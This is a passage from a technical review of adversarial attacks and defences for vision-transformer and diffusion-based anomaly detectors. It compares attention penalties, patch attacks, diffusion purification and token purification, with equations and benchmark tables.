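| 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | impossible |

Spreading attention makes it harder to push the two outputs apart. At a = 0.4, an attacker has to change the tokens five times as much as at a = 0. But however widely attention spreads, it does not dampen a change that moves both tokens the same way. An attacker can cause a false alarm by raising every patch score in a normal image together, which resembles this undamped case. Flipping the map of a defective image requires raising some scores and lowering others, so wider attention might make that attack harder.

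When attention is fully even, the attacker can no longer push the outputs apart at all. λ_max does not reflect this because the pseudo-inverse leaves out the direction it cannot invert. λ_max returns to 1, the same value as for the narrowest attention, so the two extremes look equally vulnerable.

Another problem is that the inequality puts an upper limit on the change the attacker needs, whereas a proof of robustness would need a lower limit. If the upper limit rises from 1 to 5, the attacker may still need only 1, as happens when both outputs move the same way. U also varies with the attack, because it contains ΔS.

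A real transformer layer weakens the effect further because it adds the old tokens to the output of attention, so an opposite change can bypass the attention step. With this addition, pushing the outputs apart takes only twice as large a change at a = 0.5 as at a = 0. The derivation concerns the transformer's first layer, while PatchGuard's penalty acts on the last. The argument may have led to a useful penalty, but it does not explain why the penalty works.

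### A bound on sensitivity

A bound in the right direction has to limit how much the output can change for a given change in the tokens. No such limit holds for every possible input, because, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains in a review of the subject, the bound for standard attention grows with the number of tokens and with their size. Around a particular input, however, a limit does exist. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved one that depends on how attention spreads:

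$$\lVert J\rVert\le\lVert W_v\rVert\Big(\lVert P\rVert+2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\max_i\lVert \mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_i^{\top}p_i\rVert\Big)$$

J contains the derivatives of the attention output with respect to the tokens, and its norm is the largest factor by which attention can amplify a tiny change to them. P is the attention matrix, p_i is its row for token i, and A combines the query and key matrices. The first term covers the effect of a change through the values, with the attention weights held fixed, and the second covers its effect through the attention weights.

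The second term is small when attention is very wide or very narrow. For a token that spreads its weight evenly over 256 others, the norm inside the maximum is 1/256, and for a token that puts all its weight on one other, it is 0. The norm is largest, at 0.5, for a token that splits its weight equally between two others, because a slight change in the match values shifts its weight from one to the other. So as very narrow attention widens, the network could become more sensitive before it becomes less so.

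The first term depends on whether tokens attend to the same token. If every token attends only to itself, the norm of P is 1, as it is for perfectly even attention. If all 256 tokens attend only to the same token, the norm is √256 = 16, because a change to that token reaches every output at full strength. Attention degree is 1 in both narrow cases, even though the second is 16 times as sensitive by this measure.

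Yudin and colleagues turned the second term into a training penalty and tested it on image classifiers without adversarial training. One version, which pushes each token's attention towards either extreme, raised CIFAR-100 accuracy under four-step PGD at 4/255 from 13.1% to 18.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. A version that allows more freedom towards even attention reached 15.5% under the same attack. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the better of the two reached only 3.6%, against 2.1% without a penalty. Controlling attention alone evidently does not make a model robust, and the version with more freedom towards even attention was the less robust of the two under PGD.

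Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that trained transformers often come close to the shared case. In the deeper layers, nearly all tokens attend to the same few tokens, and random noise in the image can change which ones. They add a penalty that makes different tokens attend to different places. This differs from PatchGuard's aim of even attention, because perfectly even attention is identical for every token. Combined with a step that averages neighbouring tokens, the penalty lowered the error measure from 46.1 to 43.7 on a benchmark of photographs with natural corruptions such as blur and noise, which does not test resistance to attacks.

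### What PatchGuard's experiments add

Nafez and colleagues sorted brain scans from BraTS2021 into five groups by attention degree and measured how far localisation AUROC fell under PGD in each group. It fell less in groups with a higher attention degree, both for an ordinarily trained model and for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model also had a higher attention degree overall.

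Attention degree might predict robustness without causing it, though, because scans also differ in other ways. A large, bright tumour, for example, might both draw attention from many tokens and be harder to hide. Adversarial training changes the whole network, so the higher attention degree that comes with it could also be a side effect.

Experiments that change the model are more informative. The table shows AUROC in per cent on MVTec AD, with attacks at 8/255. All the models had adversarial training on the same kind of artificial defects.

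| Model | Detection, clean | Detection, attacked | Localisation, clean | Localisation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, no penalty | 89.3 | 60.7 | 93.5 | 65.3 |
| Full attention, standard penalty | 88.1 | 71.1 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| Full attention, penalty doubled | 86.2 | 70.1 | 91.0 | 68.9 |
| Full attention, penalty times five | 80.1 | 64.1 | 84.7 | 65.6 |
| BigBird attention, no penalty | 86.7 | 51.7 | 91.4 | 53.1 |
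| BigBird attention, standard penalty | 85.6 | 63.0 | 90.0 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-50 instead of the transformer | 88.1 | 27.6 | 87.1 | 28.3 |
| U-Net instead of the transformer | 84.7 | 15.1 | 85.4 | 17.8 |

The standard penalty raises detection under attack by 10.4 points and lowers detection on clean images by 1.2 points. On VisA, BTAD and BraTS2021, the gain under attack is 8 to 11 points for detection and 11 to 13 for localisation. Making the penalty five times as strong removes most of this gain and lowers clean detection by nine points. Nafez and colleagues attribute this to an unstable loss. Another likely reason is that when attention is perfectly even, every token receives the same average, so the attention layer no longer helps to tell a defect from its surroundings.

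BigBird is a sparse form of attention in which each token attends to only some of the others. Without the penalty, switching from full attention to BigBird lowers detection under attack by 9 points on MVTec AD and 13 on VisA. Clean detection on VisA is almost the same with either kind of attention (90.3% and 90.1%), so general weakness does not explain the drop there. The penalty helps BigBird about as much as it helps full attention. Wider attention and more even weights thus seem to help separately, at least against small changes spread over the whole image.

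This is the best evidence for Nafez and colleagues' view, but it does not establish the cause. The tables give one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs, and they do not list each model's attention degree. The penalty is also part of the loss that the training attack is designed to raise, so switching it on changes the attacked images as well as the attention. Flatter attention could also make harmful changes harder for PGD to find, even if the model is no more stable. Testing with an attack aimed at the attention weights would help rule that out.

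### Replacing the transformer

The convolutional networks ResNet-50 and U-Net do far worse under attack than any of the transformers. The 43-point gap between ResNet-50 and PatchGuard is much larger than the effect of either the penalty or BigBird, so we shouldn't credit all of it to attention.

The ResNet-50 version cuts the image into patches and scores each one without using its surroundings, whereas an ordinary convolutional detector uses a good deal of context. The comparison is therefore between a transformer with context and a convolutional network without it. Scoring patches separately limits how far a local change can spread, which makes small receptive fields useful for certified defences, but it does not provide this protection when the attacker can alter every patch.

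U-Net does use the context around each pixel, because it shrinks the image in stages before enlarging it again and scoring individual pixels. It is still the weakest model in the table, so wide context alone is not enough. But U-Net's image score has to be computed from its pixel scores by a different rule, and the penalty cannot be applied to it because it has no attention weights. Nafez and colleagues kept the transformer's training settings for ResNet-50 to make the comparison fair, but those settings may handicap a convolutional network.

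COBRA's robust detection is close to PatchGuard's at 2/255, which also makes it unlikely that convolution is the main problem. Making the transformer larger does not help either. Nafez and colleagues obtained 71.1% under attack with the small version, and 71.0% and 70.6% with the two bigger ones.

### Drawing all attention to one patch

An adversarial patch exploits the fact that every token can attend to any other. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers by placing a 16 × 16 pixel square in the top left corner of the image. The square filled exactly one of the 196 image patches, about 0.5% of the picture. They aimed to make all the other tokens attend to it.

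This is possible because, in many trained transformers, the queries form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. An attacker who moves a single key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for nearly all the queries at once. The corresponding tokens then receive the attacker's values instead of information from the rest of the image.

Ordinary PGD tends to miss this route. A change to a token affects the output through the values and through the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller, because softmax flattens out when one match is much better than the others. PGD therefore treats the weights almost as constants. Their attack, Attention-Fool, adds a second goal, which is to raise the match between every query and the patch's key before softmax:

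$$L_{kq}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{q_j^{\top}k_{i^*}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here n is the number of tokens, i* is the token under the adversarial patch, and the attack combines this quantity over all heads and layers. A variant targets only the extra token that stands for the whole image. Against a medium-sized vision transformer, plain PGD with 250 steps reduced accuracy from 85.0% to 13.5%, and the variant reduced it to 2.6%. With momentum, a further improvement to PGD, accuracy fell to 0.1%. ResNet-50 still classified 49.0% of the images correctly under PGD with momentum. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that a patch in the middle of the image might have lowered ResNet-50's accuracy more.

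They also attacked DETR, an object detector that passes the features of a convolutional network through a transformer. On one version, a corner patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced the mean average precision from 54.4% to 31.8% with the ordinary attack goal and to 2.1% with Attention-Fool. The score excluded objects that mostly overlapped the patch, so nearly all the objects the detector missed were elsewhere in the image. This is the closest published parallel to a sticker that hides a defect it doesn't cover.

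Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, found the same weakness in models that label every pixel. They put a 150 × 150-pixel square in a corner of the image and tried to make the model assign labels of their choice to the rest. The figures below give the overlap (mIoU) between the model's output and the attacker's labels, so a high value means the attack worked.

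| Model | How far its tokens can attend | Overlap with attacker's labels |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, convolutional | no attention | 5.9% |
| PoolFormer, transformer with local averaging instead of attention | no attention | 9.6% |
| Swin, transformer | nearby windows | 29.3% |
| ResNet-50 with an added attention layer | whole image | 40.4% |
| Standard vision transformer | whole image | 74.6% |

PoolFormer, a transformer without attention, resists the patch, while the extended ResNet-50, a convolutional network with attention, does not. The models differ in other ways, but these two rows make attention the most likely cause of the vulnerability.

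Yuan and colleagues then limited the weight that any token can receive. Their method squeezes the match values into a fixed range before softmax:

$$A'=\frac12\Big(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\Big)\log\Big((N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}\Big)$$

With N = 256 tokens and a cap of T = 0.3, the match values lie between 0 and 4.69. Even if one token gets the highest value and all the others get 0, that token's weight is 109/(109 + 255), or 0.3. On one segmentation transformer, the cap reduced the overlap with the attacker's labels from 49.3% to 34.1%, while performance on clean images hardly changed (48.3% and 48.1%).

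Like PatchGuard, this remedy takes weight away from the strongest matches, but it does so to spread attention rather than to limit an adversarial patch. Attention can reach widely without being evenly spread, and a patch attack needs both wide reach and uneven weights. If attention stayed even, a single token would contribute only 0.4% of the weight in each output, though an attacker might partly compensate by making that token's value vector very large.

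### Small changes everywhere or large changes in one place

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, under attacks of varying strength and spread. Neither classifier had adversarial training. When the attacker could change one image patch by at most 8/255, DeiT-S had an accuracy of 66.8% and ResNet-50 51.2%. When the limit was 128/255, DeiT-S was less accurate than ResNet-50, at 14.5% compared with 24.6%.

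Spreading the attack out reverses the ranking. When 0.5% of the image's pixels were altered, all within a single patch, DeiT-S scored 7.9% and ResNet-50 24.0%. When the attacker could choose the same number of pixels from anywhere in the image, DeiT-S scored 3.6% and ResNet-50 0.2%. Convolutional networks suffer more from weak or scattered changes and transformers from strong, concentrated ones, so neither kind of network is more robust in general.

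Fu, Zhang and colleagues also found that under ordinary attacks, transformers with local attention were more vulnerable than those with global attention. Yuan and colleagues found that transformers with global attention were more vulnerable to patch attacks. They suggest this is because the attack was confined to one place and because their task was to label every pixel, so a disturbance that spreads does damage everywhere. PatchGuard helps to separate these reasons because it also produces an output for every location, but was tested against small changes to the whole image. It did better with full attention than with BigBird, so the type of attack seems to matter more than the type of task.

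Imperceptible changes to an image can still do great harm through attention. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR with image changes of at most 8/255. They used ten steps of PGD to push the match values of the tokens on each object towards a chosen pattern, without using the detector's output. Pushing them towards perfectly even attention, which PatchGuard's penalty encourages, reduced mean average precision from 42.1% to 1.0%. Reversing the order of the match values reduced it to 1.3%, and shuffling them reduced it to 2.6%. Random noise of the same strength reduced it only to 39.9%.

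Narrow attention did not protect a detector in which each token reads only a few sampled points. The same budget reduced its mean average precision from 56.8% to 4.7% with the even pattern and to 1.4% with the reversed one. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the weakness to the disruption of attention itself. But the change to the image also passes through the convolutional or transformer network that feeds the attention layers, and it may directly damage the features that network produces. The success of the even pattern does not contradict PatchGuard. DETR learned to rely on uneven attention and fails when an attacker removes it, whereas PatchGuard learns to work with attention that is already more even.

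Whether wider attention protects an anomaly detector thus depends on what the attacker has access to. Wide, even attention probably helps an adversarially trained model resist slight changes to every pixel of the image file. But if the attacker can put a sticker on the product, wide attention makes the model more vulnerable unless something limits the weight that one token can gain. PatchGuard's penalty flattens attention only in the last layer, and its training attacks never exceed 8/255, so a strong patch could still take over an earlier layer. Nafez and colleagues tested neither an adversarial patch nor an attack aimed at the attention weights.

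## Cleaning the image or its features at test time

PatchGuard and COBRA each need a new network and long training against attacks. Purification leaves the detector unchanged and adds a step at test time that tries to remove the attacker's change from the image, or from the tokens a transformer computes from it, before the detector scores them. The idea comes from image classification, where a purifier can safely push an image towards typical ones because a slightly more average-looking cat is still a cat. In anomaly detection, the same push can erase the defect itself, such as a scratch on a screw. Defects and attacks are both departures from normal images, and training on normal images alone does not teach a purifier to remove the attack and keep the defect.

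### A purifier in front of a detector

Most recent purifiers are diffusion models. During training, such a network receives images with added random noise and learns to predict the noise. In a process of 1,000 steps, the noisy version of an image x₀ at step t is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where ε (here not the attack budget) is Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published for classifiers in 2022, adds noise up to a chosen step and then uses the network to take it out again. The noise is meant to drown the attack, so that both disappear together. With the standard schedule, 25 steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 12 on the 255 scale, 100 steps about 43, and 200 steps about 92. An attack of 2/255 is small beside all of these, but many defects are also small beside the last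 two.

Cao and colleagues ran images through DiffPure before passing them to CFA, the convolutional detector that had a detection AUROC of 100% on toothbrushes until they attacked it. The table shows detection AUROC in per cent, with attacks at 2/255.

| Diffusion steps | Toothbrush, clean | Toothbrush, attacked | MVTec AD, clean | MVTec AD, attacked | VisA, clean | VisA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
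| 5 | 93.6 | 32.2 | 93.2 | 22.7 | 89.0 | 4.2 |
| 25 | 95.0 | 47.8 | 89.6 | 42.4 | 84.2 | 30.8 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 50.6 | 85.3 | 50.3 | 79.4 | 38.0 |
| 100 | 74.7 | 34.2 | 78.7 | 53.2 | 70.6 | 34.3 |
| 200 | 47.5 | 9.4 | 68.3 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 33.6 |
| 300 | 36.4 | 19.7 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 56.0 | 40.0 |

With 25 steps, the detector still finds defective toothbrushes when there is no attack, but enough of an attack survives to reduce its performance to chance. With 200 steps, the purifier erases the defects, so the detector cannot tell defective toothbrushes from normal ones even without an attack. The result under attack is even worse, at 9.4%, because defective and normal toothbrushes would otherwise score nearly the same, and the little that remains of the attack is enough to reverse their order.

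Cao and colleagues conclude that no purification level can both remove the attack and preserve the defect, which is true of the averages on MVTec AD and VisA but not of every product. On bottles, 100 steps give 98.5% on clean images and 95.6% under attack, perhaps because a broken bottle is too badly damaged for the purifier to repair. On BTAD, the same setting averages 89.8% on clean images and 74.6% under attack. A factory with one product and large defects might therefore find a usable level.

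Classifiers face a milder form of this trade-off. According to *NADD* (2026), stronger noise removes more of an attack but makes the restored image more likely to belong to a different class. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, attribute this to adding equal noise to all pixels, which damages normal ones, so they vary the amount across the image. For anomaly detection, this would help only if the strong noise avoided the defect, whose position the detector still has to find. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original input and mostly smooth the perturbation or turn it in a consistent direction. Smoothing is especially risky when the defect is a hairline scratch.

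### Using the repair as the anomaly score

Cao and colleagues' own method, AdvRAD, makes use of the erasure. They train a diffusion model on normal images, let it remove the defect and the attack together, and measure how much the result differs from the input. The model no longer has to distinguish a defect from an attack. By default it adds k = 100 steps of noise at once and removes it in a single calculation:

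$$x_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,\qquad \tilde x=\frac{x_k-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}}$$

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. Inserting the first equation into the second gives

$$\tilde x-x=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_k}}\,\big(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_k,k)\big)$$

The reconstruction error at each pixel is the error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a constant. On a normal surface, the prediction is accurate and the error is small. On a defect, the network treats part of the defect as noise, so that part is removed from the reconstruction and appears in the error.

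If the network also removes an attack, the attack adds to the error, but only by as much as it changed the image. A removed attack of 2 steps out of 255 adds at most 2² to the squared error of a colour value, while a removed defect that differs from its surroundings by 50 steps adds 50², or 625 times as much. To do damage, the attacker therefore has to change what the network predicts.

AdvRAD computes the squared error at full, half, quarter and eighth resolution, averages the four maps and smooths the result. It then subtracts the average error map of the normal training images, because it always reconstructs edges and fine print slightly wrong, and takes the largest remaining deviation as the anomaly score. The network is a U-Net with some attention at a resolution of 16 × 16, so AdvRAD is not a vision transformer method. It produces an error map, but Cao and colleagues report only image-level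 detection.

At 2/255, AdvRAD's AUROC falls from 93.9% to 81.1% on MVTec AD, from 96.3% to 81.3% on VisA, and from 93.2% to 87.8% on BTAD. Undefended CFA falls to 0.2%, 0.7% and 15.2% on the same datasets. AdvRAD's result on MVTec AD is close to PatchGuard's 80.3% at the same budget, and its clean detection is better, though the attacks differed. Results vary widely between products. AUROC under attack stays at 99.6% for grids, but drops from 94.4% to 39.0% for pills and from 79.2% to 38.9% for cables. DiffPure with CFA does better on cables, reaching 63.4% with 300 steps.

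The amount of noise affects AdvRAD much less than it did DiffPure. With 200 steps of noise, AdvRAD still averages 91.4% on clean images of MVTec AD, whereas DiffPure with CFA dropped to 68.3%. Removing the noise in one calculation also works at least as well as removing it gradually. On screws, the single calculation gives 99.3% and the full 100 steps give 96.4%. The single calculation takes half a second per image on an old graphics card, compared with 46 seconds for the full 100 steps.

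Scoring by reconstruction does not by itself make a detector robust. AnoDDPM, an earlier diffusion method for brain scans, works in the same way but uses simplex noise, which is nearly the same at neighbouring pixels. With the single-calculation shortcut, it scores 83.2% on clean MVTec AD images and 35.3% under attack. A possible reason is that this noise leaves the attack's fine pattern intact.

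### Stronger attacks on AdvRAD

AdvRAD draws new noise for every image, so a gradient computed for one draw may mislead the attacker on the next. Attackers can get around this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws. With 20 draws, EOT lowers AdvRAD's AUROC on VisA from 81.3% to 73.9%. Cao and colleagues call this a slight drop, but AUROC on cashews falls from 72.4% to 51.2%. AutoAttack causes a larger drop. On bottles, grids, toothbrushes and wood, four of the six MVTec AD categories where AdvRAD had done best, average AUROC falls from 96.9% under PGD to 80.1% under AutoAttack, and to 75.6% when AutoAttack also averages over draws.

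A third test is less informative. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces a step that has no usable gradient with a simpler one, often by pretending that the purifier returns its input unchanged. AdvRAD scores 88.3% under BPDA, higher than under ordinary PGD. *Shared Vulnerabilities* explains why such results are common for diffusion models. A light blur or JPEG compression really does return almost the same image, so the pretence works, but a diffusion model changes even clean images considerably and the resulting gradient is wrong. (The random noise also allows Cao and colleagues to prove a certificate against small Euclidean changes.)

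### How much of a defect disappears

AdvRAD depends on the diffusion model removing the defect. In *SurvAD*, Zhang (2026) measured how much of a defect survives reconstruction in several diffusion detectors, without attacks. In DeCo-Diff, one of the strongest, a typical artificial defect on an MVTec AD image keeps 34% of its strength after one step of reconstruction and 58% after five. For real defects, measured against the most similar normal image, the figures are 59% and 79%. GLAD, the diffusion detector that Nafez and colleagues attacked, keeps only 20% to 23% of an artificial defect.

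More steps leave more of the defect behind because of how the usual deterministic sampler moves from one noise level to the next. Let a_k be the share of the defect in the current noisy image, ℓ_k the share in the network's prediction of the clean image, and ρ_k the ratio of the new noise level to the old. Then

$$a_{k+1}=\rho_k\,a_k+(1-\rho_k)\,\ell_k$$

If ρ_k is 0.5, half of the defect stays in the next image even when the network's prediction contains no trace of it. The network was not trained on such partly repaired images, and it keeps a growing share of the defect in its input, from 34% at the first of DeCo-Diff's five steps to 95% at the last. AdvRAD's multi-step version adds fresh noise at each step, which weakens this effect but does not remove it. The remaining effect may be one reason why a single calculation did better.

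The same equation also applies to normal details. Cutting DeCo-Diff from five steps to one removes more of the defects but also more of the normal pattern on textured surfaces. Average precision for localisation falls by about 22 points on carpet and leather but rises by 3 on grids. Carpet is also AdvRAD's weakest category on clean images, at 73.8%, though it performs well on leather.

Zhang's derivation does not depend on the type of departure from normal, so it should also hold for an attack. For DiffPure to work, the attack would have to fade much faster than the defect over the same steps. For AdvRAD to work, both have to fade faster than normal detail, which is more realistic because the network learned to reproduce normal detail. Zhang found that DeCo-Diff keeps more of a normal detail than of a defect at every noise level.

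### A stand-in for the memory bank

Another approach cleans the tokens instead of the image. It suits detectors such as AnomalyDINO, which use a frozen transformer and a memory bank and have no training stage that could include attacks. Testing such a defence first requires a good attack on the memory bank. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) used a stand-in for the bank, a linear classifier trained on the annotated defect masks to label each token as normal or defective. A single gradient step of 8/255 through this classifier lowered AnomalyDINO's detection AUROC on MVTec AD to 59.7% with four normal images per category in the bank.

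In their later work, they replaced the classifier with the DistanceProbe, which has three layers and predicts log(1 + d), where d is the nearest-neighbour distance. It is trained on 50 normal images that are not in the bank. On held-out images, the predicted and true distances have a rank correlation above 0.85 in every category. PGD-20 through the DistanceProbe brings the same detector down to 25.8%. The number of steps and the stand-in both changed, so it is unclear which mattered more. The DistanceProbe was also trained only on normal tokens, whose distances are small, so it has to extrapolate when the attack tries to hide a defect.

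The 2025 work proposed flagging attacked images instead of cleaning them. The method converts the anomaly score into a probability with a fitted logistic curve and flags images whose probability is close to 50%. After the single-step attack, more images fell in this uncertain range. A stronger attack can push a score past the range entirely, so the flag may work best against attacks that only partly succeed. Fitting the curve also used a fifth of the labelled test images, including defective ones, which a one-class detector would not have.

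### Shifting the grid and correcting the tokens

The newer defence has two parts, PatchShift and FeaturePurifier. PatchShift makes use of the fixed grid along which a transformer cuts an image into patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin studied in 2022 how changes to single patches affect vision transformers, and Khan and Krawczyk build on the idea that an attack tuned to one grid becomes less effective when the grid moves. PatchShift scores the original image and seven copies cropped by up to 7 pixels at the top and left, which is half the width of a 14-pixel patch. It then stretches the eight anomaly maps to the same size and takes the median at each position.

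Taking the median limits the effect of up to three bad views out of eight. If five views give a normal patch a distance of 0.1 and the attack still works in the other three, which give 0.9, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0.1. PatchShift then applies a second median over each 3 × 3 block of the map. This removes isolated false alarms, but it can also erase a real defect one patch wide, such as a straight scratch, which fills only three of the nine cells.

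FeaturePurifier is a small network that corrects each token p before the search in the memory bank:

$$h(p)=p+V_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(V_1p+c_1)+c_2$$

V₁ and V₂ are learned matrices and c₁ and c₂ learned vectors. V₂ and c₂ start at zero, so at first the network returns every token unchanged. It trains on the few normal images that fill the memory bank. Each one supplies its clean tokens p_n and altered tokens p̃_n from five copies of the image, one attacked through the DistanceProbe and four with random noise. The loss over N such pairs is

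$$\mathcal{L}=\frac1N\sum_n\lVert h(\tilde p_n)-p_n\rVert^2+\frac1N\sum_n\lVert h(p_n)-p_n\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the network for turning an altered token back into the clean one, and the second penalises it for changing a token that was already clean. Four images with 1,024 patches each give 20,480 pairs. Besides these four images in the bank, the defence depends indirectly on 50 other normal images used for the DistanceProbe.

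Like a model adversarially trained on normal images alone, FeaturePurifier is never trained to move a defect's token back away from normal after an attack has shifted it towards normal. It may therefore be better at preventing false alarms than at recovering hidden defects, but the published AUROCs combine the two.

### Results with four normal images

The table gives results in per cent for a bank of four normal images per category and PGD-20 at 8/255.

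| Dataset and measure | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, detection AUROC | 97.5 | 25.8 | 97.7 | 76.2 |
| MVTec AD, PRO | 92.4 | 11.3 | 91.9 | 64.4 |
| VisA, detection AUROC | 91.2 | 24.9 | 89.5 | 61.8 |
| VisA, PRO | 92.5 | 20.7 | 91.3 | 72.1 |
| MPDD, detection AUROC | 78.7 | 32.1 | 76.3 | 59.4 |
| MPDD, PRO | 90.5 | 5.9 | 84.4 | 59.2 |

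The defence barely reduces performance on clean MVTec AD images, whereas PatchGuard's clean detection is about ten points below the best undefended detectors'. Under attack, localisation recovers well on all three datasets, but detection on VisA and MPDD is only about ten points better than guessing. On MVTec AD, increasing the number of normal images from one to eight raises detection under attack from 65.1% to 82.6% and PRO from 53.4% to 67.9%.

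Under attack, the purifier-defended detector localises anomalies better on textures than on objects, the reverse of PatchGuard. Its pixel AUROC averages 92.0% on the five textures of MVTec AD and 75.6% on the ten objects, compared with 59.6% and 80.9% for PatchGuard. Any part of a piece of leather looks much like any other, so four images probably contain nearly all the information the purifier needs. A transistor has parts that occur only once per image, and its PRO under attack is only 19.4%. On screws, the detection AUROC is 24.1%, so the defended detector still gives the normal image a higher anomaly score than the anomalous one in most pairs.

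Khan and Krawczyk also tested each part alone, with four normal images and the same attack.

| Defence | MVTec AD, detection | MVTec AD, PRO | VisA, detection | VisA, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchShift only | 53.7 | 40.1 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| FeaturePurifier only | 78.4 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 59.6 |
| Both | 76.2 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 72.1 |

FeaturePurifier accounts for the gain in detection, which PatchShift slightly reduces. PatchShift improves localisation, adding about 12 points of PRO on each dataset, but it slows the system because every image passes through the transformer eight times. With a single view, the system handles 103 images per second, only 1.2 times slower than without a defence, and the resulting loss in performance is mostly in PRO.

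Larger versions of DINOv2 did worse than the small one. On MVTec AD under attack, detection was 76.2% with the small version, 68.0% with the medium-sized one and 69.8% with the large one, and PRO was 64.4%, 51.3% and 46.1%. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that a deeper network amplifies small changes more. The purifier could also be the cause. Its hidden layer grows with token length, so it has about 0.3 million weights for the small transformer and 2.1 million for the large one, but it still learns from four images.

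### An attacker who knows about the defence

The attacks so far were computed against the detector without its defence. An attacker who also knows about PatchShift and FeaturePurifier can compute gradients through both, using EOT to average over ten random shifts and BPDA to approximate the gradient through the cropping. On MVTec AD, this adaptive attack lowers detection from 76.2% to 67.1% but leaves PRO unchanged at 64.9%. On MPDD, detection falls to 55.4% and PRO to 52.1%.

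On VisA, the better-informed attack did less damage than the simple one, leaving detection AUROC at 62.5% compared with 61.8%, and PRO at 79.1% compared with 72.1%. An attacker with more information can still use the simple attack, so the lower figure for each metric is the fairer estimate of robustness, and even that may be too high if a better adaptive attack exists.

The choice of attack also affects the comparison with adversarial training. Khan and Krawczyk ran PatchGuard under PGD-20 and obtained 68.3% for detection on MVTec AD, eight points below their own method. But PatchGuard has no separate defence for an attacker to overlook, so the right comparison is with their method's 67.1% under the adaptive attack, which removes the lead. PatchGuard is well ahead in detection on VisA (75.8%) and MPDD (70.6%). In pixel AUROC under the simple attack, the purified detector leads on MVTec AD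 (81.0% against 75.5%) and VisA (91.2% against 85.1%) and trails on MPDD (77.2% against 83.7%). That is still a good result for a method that needs so few normal images and does not change the transformer.

### Whether the purifier also cleans away defects

FeaturePurifier could have the same problem as DiffPure. Its loss is computed only on normal images and their altered copies, so training doesn't determine what it does to the token of a real defect. If that token resembles an attacked normal one, the purifier may well move it towards the memory bank and lower its anomaly score.

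There is little sign of this on MVTec AD, where clean PRO falls by only half a point. On MPDD, clean PRO with four normal images falls from 90.5% to 84.4%, and most of the loss comes from one product, a white metal bracket. With the defence, the bracket's clean PRO is 90.4% with one normal image, 82.1% with two, 61.4% with four and 68.2% with eight. The other five products stay level or improve between one image and four.

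More normal images help the undefended detector, whose average PRO on MPDD rises from 88.4% with one image to 90.5% with four. The 3 × 3 median can't explain the bracket's decline, because it is the same whatever the number of images. That leaves the purifier, which has more training data as images are added and may learn a stronger correction. With four images, the results vary by 15 points between runs with different normal images, so the damage seems to depend on which images the purifier is trained on.

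This fits the suspicion that the purifier pulls some defects towards normal, but one product in three runs is weak evidence. The purifier might instead be raising the scores of normal parts of the bracket, which would also reduce PRO. Comparing the distances of defective tokens before and after purification would distinguish these explanations, but Khan and Krawczyk do not report them. A simple safeguard would be to include pseudo-anomalies in the second term of the loss, so that the purifier also learns to leave defects unchanged.

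### Denoising before a frozen transformer

*Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) purifies images with a diffusion model before passing them to a frozen DINOv2 with small networks on top for several tasks. One of these is segmentation, which requires an output for every location. Ten steps of noise left segmentation almost unchanged on clean images but gave little protection against stronger attacks. At 396 steps, attacks had little effect, but the overlap with the correct labels (mIoU) on clean images fell from 79.3% to 61.3%. In one example, the purifier removed a boat from the picture and left the segmentation map empty, so purification can also remove a defect as small as a scratch.

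*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method, dithering, an old printing technique that imitates many shades with few. With three levels per colour channel, each value becomes 0, 127.5 or 255. The Floyd–Steinberg method goes through the pixels row by row, rounds each one to the nearest level and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet reached. A value of 60 becomes 0, and the missing 60 makes the next few pixels more likely to round up. This roughly preserves the average brightness of an area but scrambles the fine pattern of an attack. A blur afterwards smooths out the dots.

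The table gives mIoU in per cent for the small DINOv2 at 3/255. The structure invariant attack (SIA) averages its gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation still works after preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | Clean | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 10.5 | 21.3 |
| Diffusion, 10 steps | 79.0 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| Diffusion, 396 steps | 61.3 | 61.5 | 61.5 |
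| Blur | 71.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 |
| Dithering, three levels | 73.0 | 71.0 | 60.8 |
| Dithering, three levels, then blur | 72.1 | 71.4 | 64.6 |

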